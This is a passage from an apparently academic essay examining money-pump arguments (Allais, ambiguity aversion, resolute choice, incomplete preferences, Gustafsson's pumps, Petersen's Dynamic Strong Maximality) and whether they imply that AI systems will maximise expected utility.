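Allais's original question was slightly different. The first choice was between £1m for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5m, an 89% chance of £1m and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between a 10% chance of £5m and an 11% chance of £1m. Preferring the certain £1m in the first choice and the 10% chance of £5m in the second doesn't strictly violate Independence as the theorem states it, because these preferences don't determine how the agent ranks £1m against a 10/11 chance of £5m.

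Gustafsson has a separate pump for this version. A fair coin decides what the agent holds. After heads, it holds an 11% chance of £1m, and after tails, it holds the gamble with three possible results. The trader will then offer, for two pennies, to swap the agent's holding for the option it prefers in that pair, and the agent would pay in either case. Before the toss, however, the agent has a 5% chance of £5m, a 50% chance of £1m and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps. So if the trader offers, before the toss, to drop the swaps for one penny, the agent accepts because it would rather pay one penny than two for the same chances, although it could have paid nothing.

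An agent that dislikes risk has no obvious reason to reject the step before the toss. The step assumes only that the agent prefers a gamble to one that offers the same chances of the same prizes, each reduced by a penny. As Gustafsson points out, the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

### Learning that removes a possibility

A newer money pump applies to agents that dislike ambiguity. Suppose such an agent can bet £100 on the toss of a fair coin or on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls. It prefers a bet on heads to a bet on red, and a bet on tails to a bet on black, because it knows the chances for the coin but not for the urn. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) shows that the agent can foresee its preferences reversing.

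Suppose that someone will tell the agent whether the two results match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. A bet on heads pays the same as a bet on red if they match, and the same as a bet on black if they don't. If the agent learns of a mismatch, it will like a bet on red at least as much as a bet on black, or the other way round. In the first case, it prefers heads to red now but knows that it will like red at least as much as heads whatever it hears. In the second case, the same reversal happens with tails and black.

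A trader can exploit the reversal. The agent holds a bet on heads, and after the news the trader will offer the agent a penny to swap it for a bet on red. The agent would accept. Before the news, the agent still prefers heads to red, so it will pay two pennies to cancel the later offer, although it could have kept the bet on heads for free by refusing to swap.

Elga and Gustafsson's proof assumes that once an agent has learned something, its preferences depend only on what its options yield in the possibilities that remain. They call this premise Learning Elimination. If someone holding a ticket in a draw from 1 to 500 learns that the winning number is 5 or 18, what the ticket would have paid on 73 no longer matters. They distinguish this premise from the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which concerns preferences before any learning. Under Savage's principle, when two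 options have the same results in some event, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those results are. Learning Elimination is compatible with many theories that violate Savage's principle.

That makes the argument more persuasive against those theories, but the question remains whether an agent may take the past into account. In the Allais pump, an agent at node 2 has learned that it escaped the 89% chance of nothing. If it may still consider that chance, it violates Learning Elimination and the trader can't exploit it.

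### The case for separability and the alternatives

The agent in the Allais pump prefers £1m to a 10/11 chance of £5m when that is the only choice it will ever face. The pump assumes that the agent has the same preference at node 2, after it has run a large risk of getting nothing. This assumption is separability, and without it the agent's preferences don't imply that it would take the £1m. The upfront pump also assumes separability, because it assumes that the candidate would swap A for C at the last offer, as he would if nothing had come before.

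The economist Peter Hammond defended the assumption in 1988 on the grounds that only consequences should guide choice. By node 2 the 89% chance of nothing has passed, and it has no effect on what either remaining option would bring. If the agent still cares about having run the risk, the description of the consequences should include that concern, so that £1m after a narrow escape counts as a different outcome from £1m alone. Gustafsson assumes only separability, which is weaker than Hammond's full principle.

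Mark Machina, another economist, argued in 1989 that we shouldn't expect an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility to forget the risks it has run. On this view the agent at node 2 still compares whole gambles. It sees the £1m as part of an 11% chance of £1m, and the alternative as part of a 10% chance of £5m, and it prefers the 10% chance of £5m as firmly as it did at the start. It therefore turns down the £1m without going against its preferences, and has no reason to pay the £100.

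In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, though if she ignored the toss she would again want to toss a coin. Gustafsson agrees that her preference is reasonable but attributes it to her concern for fairness. Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, so the mother can ignore the past once her outcomes are properly described. This explanation fits the mother better than it fits the Allais agent, who may care only about money.

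Edward McClennen proposed an alternative, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. The agent adopts the plan it likes best at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently at a later step without the plan. McClennen describes this as cooperation between an agent's present self and its future selves. A resolute Allais agent plans to refuse both offers, refuses the £1m when it comes, and keeps its £100.

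Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, reports a game-theoretic account of whether the future selves would cooperate. It treats them as separate players, each doing what is best from its own position, and leads back to sophisticated choice. Jaffray doubts the comparison with separate players, because selves that share a mind can't bluff or conceal their intentions from each other.

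He proposes a procedure for reaching an agreement. It first removes dominated plans. Then, starting from the last choices, it lets the self at each node veto any plan that falls short of the best it could get there by more than a fixed amount. At the first node, the agent picks its favourite of the remaining plans.

Suppose that the Allais agent at node 2 values a 10/11 chance of £5m as highly as £800,000. Sticking to its plan of refusing both offers then means giving up the equivalent of £200,000. If it is willing to sacrifice up to £300,000, it keeps to the plan and gets its 10% chance of £5m without paying. If it will sacrifice only £100,000, its self at node 2 rejects the plan. Paying the £100 has already been ruled out as dominated, so the only remaining plan is to refuse the first offer and take the £1m if it is offered. This gives the agent an 11% chance of £1m, which it likes less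 than the gamble it could have had for £100. But even with limited willpower it has escaped the pump, because it hasn't paid for something it could have kept for free. Jaffray presents the procedure as tentative.

### Whether the case against resolute choice applies to machines

Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and argues that none of them is a good reply to money-pump arguments. But his objections concern what is rational, and most of them give no reason to expect that machines won't choose resolutely.

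In the simplest form, the agent follows its plan even though it now prefers not to. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because, when the agent reaches node 2, refusing the million no longer gets it anything it prefers, so whatever made the plan attractive at the start is no longer a reason to follow it. But a program can compute a plan once and then run it without reconsidering, and whether the trader gets the £100 doesn't depend on whether doing so is rational.

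In another form, the agent revises its preferences when it adopts a plan, so that it is no longer tempted to depart from the plan. Gustafsson replies that if an agent must change its preferences to escape exploitation, the money-pump argument has shown that something was wrong with the original ones. This is not enough to support the prediction that AI will maximise expected utility, because an Allais machine might prefer the gamble to £1m only while it is carrying out a plan like the one above, and still take the million whenever someone offers it outright. No utility function for money would then fit all of its choices.

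An agent might also lose the ability to depart from a plan after adopting it. Gustafsson finds this implausible for people, who can clearly abandon their plans. He adds that if an agent could bind itself, binding would be an extra option at the start, and a trader could make it so expensive that the agent would turn it down. The first objection is weak against a machine whose programmers have blocked every departure from its plans. The second applies to a machine that has to bind itself during the trading, but not to one built to keep its plans, because that machine doesn't need to buy the option.

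Gustafsson could reply that such a machine never faces the original tree, in which the later choices really are open. That is true, but it also means that the machine can't lose money in that tree.

Two further forms give the agent a preference for keeping to its plans or for not being pumped. One treats this as a preference about its other preferences, and the other builds it into the outcomes. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about keeping to plans or avoiding pumps for its own sake. By node 2 of the Allais pump, the plan is in the past, and by the dean's last trade in the original story, the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. Developers could still give a machine such a preference, whether or not it is rational. In the remaining form, the agent keeps to a plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This doesn't stop the upfront pump, because the candidate prefers C to A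 at the last offer.

Philosophers who built these pumps don't claim that they work against resolute agents. Rabinowicz accepts in *Money Pump with Foresight* that no one can exploit a resolute chooser. But he doesn't think rationality requires resoluteness, because he takes rationality to be a local requirement on actions, not a global one. He also questions whether exploitability proves irrationality, and he and Gustafsson leave that question open.

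Arif Ahmed (2017) makes a related point about a policy he calls self-regulation. It forbids an agent, where possible, to take a step that might lead to a result the agent would not have chosen from the full list at the outset. Under one natural rule for choosing from a list when preferences are circular, the job candidate would never pick A less $20 when A is on the list. Self-regulation therefore forbids him to pay the dean. Ahmed argues that the policy protects the candidate even if backward induction shows him to be irrational. Gustafsson calls this protection irrelevant to whether circular preferences are irrational, but it is what matters for the Avoidance premise.

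An Allais machine that noticed its losses could become resolute or start to maximise expected utility. By its own current standards, resolute choice is the better repair. It gives the machine the 10% chance of £5m without paying in the trader's tree, and the certain million when someone offers it outright. To maximise expected utility, the machine would have to give up one of these preferences. If it chose the repair it currently likes best, we should expect it to keep its preferences and improve its planning.

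However, a resolute machine has to know its plan at every later step, and it can plan only for offers it foresees. A machine that maximises expected utility can take surprise offers one at a time without remembering earlier ones, because each trade it accepts leaves it better off on one fixed scale. A machine with circular preferences that did the same would soon be paying for its own property. It could protect itself with, for instance, a policy of never choosing anything worse than what it turned down, but it would have to remember what it turned down. So an AI system that gets many unexpected offers and keeps few records has a practical reason to stop having circular preferences.

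The Allais machine is less vulnerable to surprise offers. Suppose it holds the 10% chance of £5m, gets through the first draw, and only then hears of the £1m. It takes the £1m without having paid anything. The trader can collect the £100 only by telling the machine about the later offer in advance, which also lets it plan. AI systems therefore seem to face more practical pressure to avoid circular preferences than to avoid violating Independence.

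### Consistent choice without money pumps

In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden asked more broadly whether money pumps justify the standard assumptions about consistent behaviour. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps, which is a weak requirement on its own, since an agent that refuses every trade can't lose by trading. They also formulated a requirement of maximal opportunism, which, as its name suggests, concerns taking the opportunities that trades present. They then proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

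They recovered consistency by adding two further conditions. Together with maximal opportunism, these imply that there is a choice function (a rule specifying what the agent chooses from each set of options) that is rationalised by an ordering and satisfies the sure-thing principle. The first property means that the agent chooses as someone with a complete and transitive ranking of the options would. The sure-thing principle is the counterpart of Independence for bets on events rather than lotteries.

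It follows that invulnerability and maximal opportunism don't imply the two extra conditions. If they did, no inconsistent behaviour could satisfy both requirements. Someone who wants to predict that AI systems will have consistent preferences therefore needs some reason, beyond avoiding losses from money pumps and securing the gains from opportunism, to expect these systems to meet the extra conditions. The result shows that inconsistent behaviour can satisfy both requirements, but not how often training or self-modification would produce it.

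### The dependence on Completeness

Separability isn't the only assumption in the background. Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity also assume Completeness.

Suppose that an agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but doesn't like A at least as much as C. If it can rank every pair, as Completeness requires, it must strictly prefer C to A, and small payments can then turn its preferences into a circle. If it can't, it may not rank A against C at all, and then a trader has no circle to exploit. The argument for full Transitivity therefore needs Completeness, although the upfront pump against circles of strict preference doesn't.

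The argument for Independence is similar. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, and consider two gambles that give A or B with probability p and C otherwise. If the agent prefers the gamble with B, a pump like the one for Allais preferences can exploit it without assuming Completeness. If the agent is indifferent between the gambles, the same pump works once A is replaced with a slightly worse A− that the agent still prefers to B. The gamble with A− is worse than the gamble with A, so the agent prefers the gamble with B to the gamble with A−. An agent that can't rank the two original gambles also violates Independence, but Gustafsson has no pump for it at this point. He rules out this case by assuming Completeness.

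His argument for Continuity relies on all three of the other axioms. His argument for Completeness relies on none of them.

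## Completeness: whether gaps in preference can be exploited

The exploitation argument needs a reason to expect that advanced AI will satisfy Completeness, the requirement that an agent can rank any two lotteries. People don't always seem to satisfy it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, someone must choose between caring for their mother and fighting for their country. They may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equally good.

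### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent that strictly prefers neither of two options either is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap, meaning it likes neither at least as much as the other. Completeness allows indifference but rules out gaps.

A small change to one option can show whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a gap in its preferences. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If someone adds a bill to one pot, the agent prefers that pot, and if someone removes a bill from it, the agent prefers the other. Now suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, the agent may well still have no preference. In that case it has a gap, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar. If A is the egg and B is the album,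 A+ is the egg plus a dollar (a sweetening) and A− is the egg less a dollar (a souring). The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but it may have a gap between B and each of A+, A and A−.

An agent that has to choose between the egg and the album will end up with one of them, whether or not it satisfies Completeness. It might toss a coin because it is indifferent or because it has a gap in its preferences, and we can't tell which from the toss alone.

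Gustafsson points out that the distinction between gaps and ties would have no practical importance if gaps behaved exactly like ties. We could take an expected utility maximiser, relabel all its ties as gaps, and get an agent that violates Completeness but is no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap must survive some souring of at least one option. He also makes the substantial assumption that a gap which survives a small souring of one option survives some small souring of the other. If the agent is so unsure how the egg compares with the album that losing a dollar with the egg wouldn't make it prefer the album, then losing some small sum with the album shouldn't make it prefer the egg.

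Gaps can also arise between a certain outcome and a gamble. In an example from the economist Robert Aumann, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. The preference need not switch at an exact probability. The person might have a gap whenever the chance of coffee is between 40% and 60%. The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem used an exact switching point to set the utility of the sandwich. An agent with a range of gaps has no such point, so no single number can represent the utility of the certain outcome.

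Philosophers call the inference from an ineffective sweetening to a preference gap the small improvement argument. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) identifies it as one of three possible arguments of the same kind, and derives the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. Some conditions are needed because an agent with no gaps can show the same pattern if it violates Transitivity. If an agent ranks every pair and the extra dollar doesn't change its attitude, it must be indifferent between the album and the egg, and also between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Yet it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg, so its preferences are intransitive, like those of the coffee drinker who couldn't taste a single lump of sugar.

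Van Hees and colleagues conclude that these arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the agent's preferences are complete. This matters for exploitation because the pumps in the last section work on an agent with complete but intransitive preferences, provided that small payments break its ties, but exploiting a gap in preferences requires a different pump.

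### A pump that preferences permit but don't require

The simplest pump for gaps, which the philosopher Ruth Chang described in 1997, needs only one souring. The agent starts with the egg and knows both offers in advance:

```
Node 1, holding the egg: offer of the album in exchange
├─ refuse → egg
└─ accept → Node 2, holding the album: offer of the egg for the album plus $1
   ├─ refuse → album
   └─ accept → egg, $1 down
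```

The agent has a gap between the egg and the album at node 1, and between the album and the egg less a dollar at node 2, so its preferences allow it to accept both offers. If it does, it follows a dominated strategy, because it pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept for free.

But the agent could refuse either swap without going against its preferences, and it would then lose nothing. The pump is therefore non-forcing, which Gustafsson thinks makes it a poor scheme for a trader. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each node, it keeps the egg half the time, ends up with the album a quarter of the time, and pays the dollar a quarter of the time. When it ends up with the album, the trader has only swapped an album for an egg, which the trader may not have wanted.

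For predicting an AI's behaviour, whether its preferences require the loss matters less than whether it will make the loss. A trader who returned every day with the same offers would steadily take money from an agent that tossed coins. Refusing the first offer would not be enough to protect the agent. In a version by Peter Hammond, the trader responds to a refusal at node 1 by offering the album for the egg plus a dollar. The agent's preferences also allow it to accept that offer, and it would then have paid a dollar more than it needed to for the album. Whether gaps lead to losses depends on what an agent does when its preferences leave the choice open.

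### Remembering what was turned down

For such choices, critics of the exploitation argument propose a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent previously turned down. An agent that swaps the egg for the album at node 1 has turned down the egg, so at node 2 the policy rules out the egg less a dollar, and the agent keeps the album. In Hammond's version, the policy bars an agent that refuses the free album from paying for it later. In both cases the policy only decides between options that the agent's preferences left open.

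The job candidate with circular preferences would have to act against one of his preferences to follow this policy. By the last offer of the upfront pump, he has turned down B, which he prefers to C, so the policy forbids him to take C, even though he prefers C to the contract he is holding.

The critics' proof that an agent with gaps never faces this conflict assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what it will be offered, and that it can work backwards from its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A at node 1 or go on to node 2, where it must choose between B and C. The policy can make the agent act against a preference at node 2 only by ruling out the option the agent prefers, say B, because B is worse than A. The agent must then take C. But C is worse than B, so by transitivity C is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would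 have seen that both options at node 2 are worse than A, and would have taken A at node 1 instead of going on to node 2.

The proof extends to any finite number of options at node 2. Foresight ensures that the policy allows at least one of them. The policy also allows any option the agent prefers to an allowed one, because if the preferred option were worse than A, the allowed one would be worse than A too, by transitivity. The agent can therefore keep moving to an option it prefers until no better one remains, and the policy allows that final option.

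The assumption about advance knowledge is necessary. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album and expects no more trades. A fire then destroys the album, and the trader offers the egg for $1 or for $2. Both offers are worse than keeping the original egg, an option the agent turned down, so the policy, applied literally, forbids both. The agent would rather pay $1 than go without the egg, so it should set the policy aside. But the gap in its preferences did not cause the loss, because an expected utility maximiser that was indifferent between the egg and the album could have made the same swap and lost the album in the same fire.

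Gustafsson objects that the agent's past should not decide its choice at node 2, because the earlier chance to keep the egg is by then a sunk cost. This objection relies on separability again, now applied to an agent that has no preference between its remaining options. Unlike a resolute agent with Allais preferences, which has to refuse a million pounds that it now wants, an agent that keeps the album gives up nothing it prefers, so it is harder to see what it gains by ignoring its history.

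### The missing coherence theorem

Supporters of the exploitation argument sometimes cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. Critics reply that no such theorems exist. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey concern which preferences are equivalent to maximising expected utility, and do not involve losses. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from conditions on degrees of belief, and involves neither preferences nor losses.

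Dutch book arguments do involve a sure loss. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. It will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent has paid £1.20 for £1. This gives the agent a reason to make its probabilities add up to one. An agent that does so may still have a gap in its preferences between an egg and an album, because the argument constrains its beliefs but not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem and Omohundro's derivation, as we saw, both assume a ranking of outcomes.

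The critics accept that money pumps exist, but deny that anyone has proved the conclusion without a substantive assumption, such as that the agent will ignore options it has turned down. A theorem could include that assumption as a premise, but it would then apply only to agents that satisfy the assumption, and whether an AI system does so is not a mathematical question.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

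Gustafsson accepts that the single-souring pump fails, and he builds a better one from the reason for its failure. He argues that a rational agent would never make the swap at node 1, even if it would go on to keep the album. The argument has four premises:

- It is irrational to make a sequence of choices that ends with the egg less a dollar when the egg was available.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs or preferences, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
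- Separability: accepting at node 2 is not irrational, because the agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar.
- Whether a choice is irrational can't depend on what the agent actually goes on to do.

The first three premises imply that if the agent makes both swaps, its mistake is the swap at node 1. The fourth implies that this swap is a mistake even if the agent then keeps the album. In support of this verdict, Gustafsson argues that an agent left with the egg less a dollar has no reason to regret its choice at node 2, where it gave up nothing that it preferred to what it got. It had already given up the egg, which it did prefer, at node 1.

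Rabinowicz disputes the second premise. Suppose an agent is undecided between two rankings. One puts the album first, then the egg, then the egg less a dollar. The other puts the album last. The first ranking supports swapping the egg for the album, and the second supports swapping the album for the egg less a dollar, so neither swap seems irrational. But both rankings put the egg above the egg less a dollar, so making both swaps is irrational. Gustafsson answers that if only the sequence is irrational, nothing at any particular moment guides the agent away from completing it. But an agent with the policy has such a guide, because at node 2 it remembers the egg.

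Gustafsson also offers a more general principle of precaution, for which he claims slightly less conclusive support. An agent should not choose an option that might turn out worse than the alternative if it has no chance of turning out better. More exactly, the agent compares the results that each option could lead to, provided that it makes no irrational choices later. It should reject X in favour of Y if some possible result of X is worse than some possible result of Y, and no possible result of Y is worse than any possible result of X. In the single-souring pump, this principle tells the agent to keep the egg. In a longer tree, it makes the agent pay:

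```
Node 1, holding the egg: offer to end the trading for $1
├─ accept → egg, $1 down
└─ refuse → Node 2, holding the egg: offer to end the trading for $2
   ├─ accept → egg, $2 down
   └─ refuse → Node 3, holding the egg: offer of the album in exchange
      ├─ accept → album
      └─ refuse → Node 4, holding the egg: offer of the album for the egg plus $1
         ├─ accept → album, $1 down
         └─ refuse → egg
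```

The agent works backwards from node 4, where it has a gap between the egg and the album less $1 and so might choose either. If it refuses at node 3, it might end up with the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and at best it will get the egg, which it doesn't prefer to the album. Precaution therefore requires it to accept the album. At node 2 it then faces a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and it might choose either because it has a gap between them. If it refuses at node 1, it might end up with the egg less $2, and otherwise it will get the album, which it doesn't prefer to the egg less $1. So Precaution requires it to pay the dollar, although it could have kept the egg without paying by refusing all four offers.

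This pump is forcing because precaution requires the agent to pay at node 1, and paying ends the trading. Gustafsson adds that a trader could ruin the agent by linking many such trees, starting with a demand for a large sum and gradually lowering it.

But it is strange for a cautious agent to pay $1 for fear of paying $2, because the agent alone decides whether it will pay $2 at node 2 or buy the album for $1 at node 4. If it knows it will do neither, it risks nothing by refusing.

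An agent with the critics' policy does know this. It could reach node 4 only by turning down the free album, so there it would keep the egg rather than pay a dollar for the album. At node 3 it could take the album or go on to keep the egg. At node 2 it would refuse to pay $2, having already refused to pay $1 for the same thing. Refusing at node 1 therefore leads to the egg or the album. Neither is worse than the egg less a dollar, and the egg is better, so the principle of precaution itself now requires the agent to refuse to pay at node 1.

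Gustafsson foresees an objection of this kind, in which an agent is certain that it will break future ties (his term) by a particular rule. He replies that none of his four premises concerns the agent's beliefs, so they should be as plausible when it is certain as when it isn't. He grants that the objection would succeed if departing from the rule were irrational. But that would contradict separability, which he defends in his case against resolute choice.

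That defence, as before, concerns what rationality requires, not whether a machine will follow its rule. The rule resembles the form of resolute choice in which an agent keeps to a plan unless it prefers to depart from it. That form fails against the upfront pump, but an agent with gaps in its preferences never prefers to depart from its rule, so it gets through Gustafsson's decision tree without paying. His pump may show, if one accepts separability, that a rational agent must fill its gaps, but it doesn't show that an AI system with gaps will lose money.

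### Whether an agent that avoids losses must have a ranking

Yudkowsky replies instead that an agent with no preference between two options will accept whichever swap completes a cycle of trades. For example, an agent might prefer a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, and Paris to Oslo, but have a preference gap between Rome and Oslo. It swaps Rome for Oslo because it has no objection. It then pays a penny to swap Oslo for Paris and another to swap Paris for Rome.

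If the agent knows which offers are coming, it can see that swapping Rome for Oslo may leave it with Oslo, Paris less a penny, or Rome less two pence. It prefers none of these to Rome and likes two of them less, so it can keep Rome. The trader has a better chance if every offer comes as a surprise, but surprise offers exploit a violation of transitivity among strict preferences, since the agent prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to Oslo without preferring Rome to Oslo.

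When strict preferences are transitive, a losing circle must cross at least two gaps. If it crossed only one, every other swap would be an improvement, and by transitivity the agent would prefer what it gave up at the gap to what it received there, so there would be no gap. The single-souring pump crosses two gaps, from the egg to the album and from the album to the egg less a dollar.

So the trader depends on an agent that is willing to swap without preferring what it gets. An agent could instead keep what it has unless it strictly prefers the offer. As long as each offer is a simple swap that it can refuse, it will never finish with something worse than an offer it refused. Every swap it has accepted since that refusal was an improvement, so if the refused offer were better than what it has now, it would also have been better than what it had then, and the agent would have accepted it.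 The agent therefore follows the critics' policy without keeping a record of past offers, and even surprise offers can't pump it.

People often behave in this way. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, argues that Completeness is neither a compelling norm nor psychologically plausible. It gives a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences, covering several habits that psychologists have treated as anomalies, including sticking with the status quo, valuing things more because one owns them, and letting sunk costs affect a decision. When a person's preferences don't settle a choice, such habits need not override anything the person cares about.

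Defenders of the exploitation argument sometimes generalise Yudkowsky's point. They say that a system that lacks a preference must still act, and that someone can exploit it unless its behaviour fits an ordering. They add that people who can profit from any such weakness will look for ways to bring about the offers needed to exploit it.

The habit of keeping what one has is a counterexample. Suppose that an agent has it, along with a gap that survives an extra dollar on either side. If the agent starts with the egg, it refuses the album plus a dollar. If it starts with the album, it refuses the egg plus a dollar. A utility function u that fits both refusals would need

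u(egg) ≥ u(album + $1) > u(album) ≥ u(egg + $1) > u(egg),

which would make the utility of the egg greater than itself. No ordering of these outcomes fits what the agent does, yet no series of swaps leaves it with less than it could have had. This part of the dispute is about behaviour, and here the critics are right.

An agent that has swapped the egg for the album and follows the policy will refuse to swap back for the egg less a dollar. Some defenders say it has now acquired a preference for the album over the egg less a dollar, so its preferences have become complete. In a single series of known offers with no chance events, an observer can always describe the agent this way, because the agent ends up with something that is not worse than anything else it could have had, and a full ranking can put that option at the top. But the observer can't write down the ranking until the agent has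 chosen, and may need a different one the next time the agent faces the same offers. Calling the agent's preferences complete therefore doesn't help us predict whether it will take the egg or the album, since its preferences don't settle that beforehand.

How much of this disagreement seems real depends on what a preference is. Bales remarks that the pump for Completeness may succeed if preferences are just dispositions to choose. Suppose an agent is disposed to take the album over the egg, and the egg less a dollar over the album. On a purely behavioural reading, these dispositions are strict preferences. Since the agent also prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar, it has a circle of strict preferences instead of a gap, and the upfront pump works on circles.

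However, the dispositions of an agent that follows the policy depend on its history. It will sometimes choose the egg less a dollar over the album, but not right after giving up the egg. The behavioural reading produces a circle of preferences only if we ignore that condition and attribute the same preference to the agent at every node, which again assumes separability. If we include the condition, we are describing an agent that avoids the loss.

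Gustafsson instead understands preferences as dispositions to form a mental ranking when comparing two options. This protects Completeness from the objection that no finite mind could store a ranking of every possible pair, because a mind could work out each ranking when needed, as a pocket calculator works out sums it hasn't stored. It also means that an agent can consistently choose one option over another without preferring it. A machine might fail to rank the egg against the album and still always take the album, because its programmers told it to take whichever comes first alphabetically. Gustafsson would say that the machine has a gap in its preferences, while a behaviourist would say that it prefers albums. Both would predict the same choices, so a trader would do equally badly against the machine whichever of them is right.

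An AI system that noticed it was losing dollars over eggs and albums could therefore end the losses in any of three ways. It could put an exact dollar value on the difference between them, which would close the gap in its preferences. It could also stop making swaps that it doesn't prefer, or remember what it has turned down. Closing the gap requires an exchange rate that its existing preferences don't supply, and the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to choose that remedy over the others.

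## Choice rules that protect incomplete preferences

If an agent with gaps in its preferences always keeps what it has unless it strictly prefers an offer, no series of simple swaps will leave it worse off. But this rule can make it miss gains, which would give it a reason to change. Can an agent keep its gaps, avoid every loss, take every sure gain, and still not behave like an expected utility maximiser?

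### Subagents with vetoes

The AI researcher John Wentworth arrived at this habit by asking what utility function the world's financial markets maximise. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) says he had decided about four years earlier that they need not maximise any. Even if each trader maximises utility and nobody can exploit the market as a whole, the trades the market will make depend on what its traders already hold.

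Wentworth argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences works like a committee of subagents. Each subagent has its own utility function and a veto, so the committee accepts a trade only if every member prefers the result. An agent with a gap between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album could consist of an egg-lover and an album-lover, who both like money. The egg-lover prefers the egg to the album even if the egg comes with a dollar less, and the album-lover prefers the album even if the egg comes with a dollar more.

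This committee escapes the single-souring pump, in which a trader offers the album for the egg and then the egg for the album plus a dollar. The egg-lover vetoes the first swap and the agent keeps its egg. The single-sweetening pump reverses the direction of the payment:

```
Node 1, holding the egg: offer of the album in exchange
├─ refuse → egg
└─ accept → Node 2, holding the album: offer of the egg plus $1 in exchange
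   ├─ refuse → album
   └─ accept → egg, $1 up
```

The egg-lover vetoes the first swap here too. The agent ends up with the egg when two swaps would have given it the egg and a dollar, which both subagents prefer. This isn't exploitation in the usual sense, because no trader has profited and the trader would have had to pay the dollar. But the agent has followed a dominated strategy, and would do so every time it faced this tree.

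### Choosing among whole plans

The committee goes wrong by voting on one swap at a time. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) instead proposes a rule for choosing among whole plans. The rule builds on work by the philosopher Richard Bradley.

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, distinguishes the choices that an agent's preferences permit, the choices they make mandatory, and the choice the agent makes. If someone takes a banana when an apple is available, we learn that their preferences permitted the banana, but not that they ruled out the apple. Under Strong Maximality, Bradley's rule for what preferences permit, the agent first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another available option. The agent then eliminates any option they rank exactly equal to one already eliminated, and repeats this until there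 are no more options to eliminate.

In his example, a teacher knows only the range in which each student's marks lie, and treats two marks as level if the ranges overlap:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equal because each is clearly better at one subject. The teacher doesn't rank Ann against Carol, because their ranges overlap in both subjects. If all three are candidates for one prize, the teacher rules out Bob because Ann ranks above him, and then rules out Carol because she ranks equal with Bob, so Ann wins. If Ann and Carol were the only candidates, the teacher could choose either.

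The teacher's ranking violates Transitivity, since Ann ranks at least as high as Bob, and Bob at least as high as Carol, but Ann doesn't rank at least as high as Carol. It satisfies a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Under this condition, an agent who likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next doesn't strictly prefer the last option to the first. The coffee drinker who can't taste the difference one lump of sugar makes violates the condition, because he is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one.

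Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option in a finite set if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. He also notes that complete, Suzumura-consistent preferences are transitive. Someone who gives up Completeness can therefore also relax Transitivity without allowing the preference cycles that money pumps rely on.

Petersen extends Bradley's rule to decisions over time and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent takes these steps:

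1. List the plans that are still available.
2. Apply Strong Maximality to them.
3. From the plans that remain, drop any that was strictly worse than another plan at an earlier node.
4. Follow any plan that is left.

Since the third step only chooses among plans that the agent's preferences already permit, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

In the single-souring tree, the agent begins with three plans: keep the egg, swap it for the album and stop, or swap it and buy it back for a dollar. Buying it back is strictly worse than keeping it, so the agent eliminates that plan and may follow either of the others. If it swaps, then at node 2 it has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so the second step eliminates neither. Buying the egg back was worse at node 1 than keeping it, so the third step eliminates that option and the agent keeps the album.

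In the single-sweetening tree, keeping the egg is strictly worse than swapping twice, so the agent must accept the album at node 1. At node 2 it may keep the album or take the egg plus a dollar, and no option available earlier was better than either outcome.

### What the rule guarantees

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if no money pump works on it, forcing or non-forcing. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. (Cubitt and Sugden's "maximal opportunism" is a separate condition.) The committee with vetoes is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

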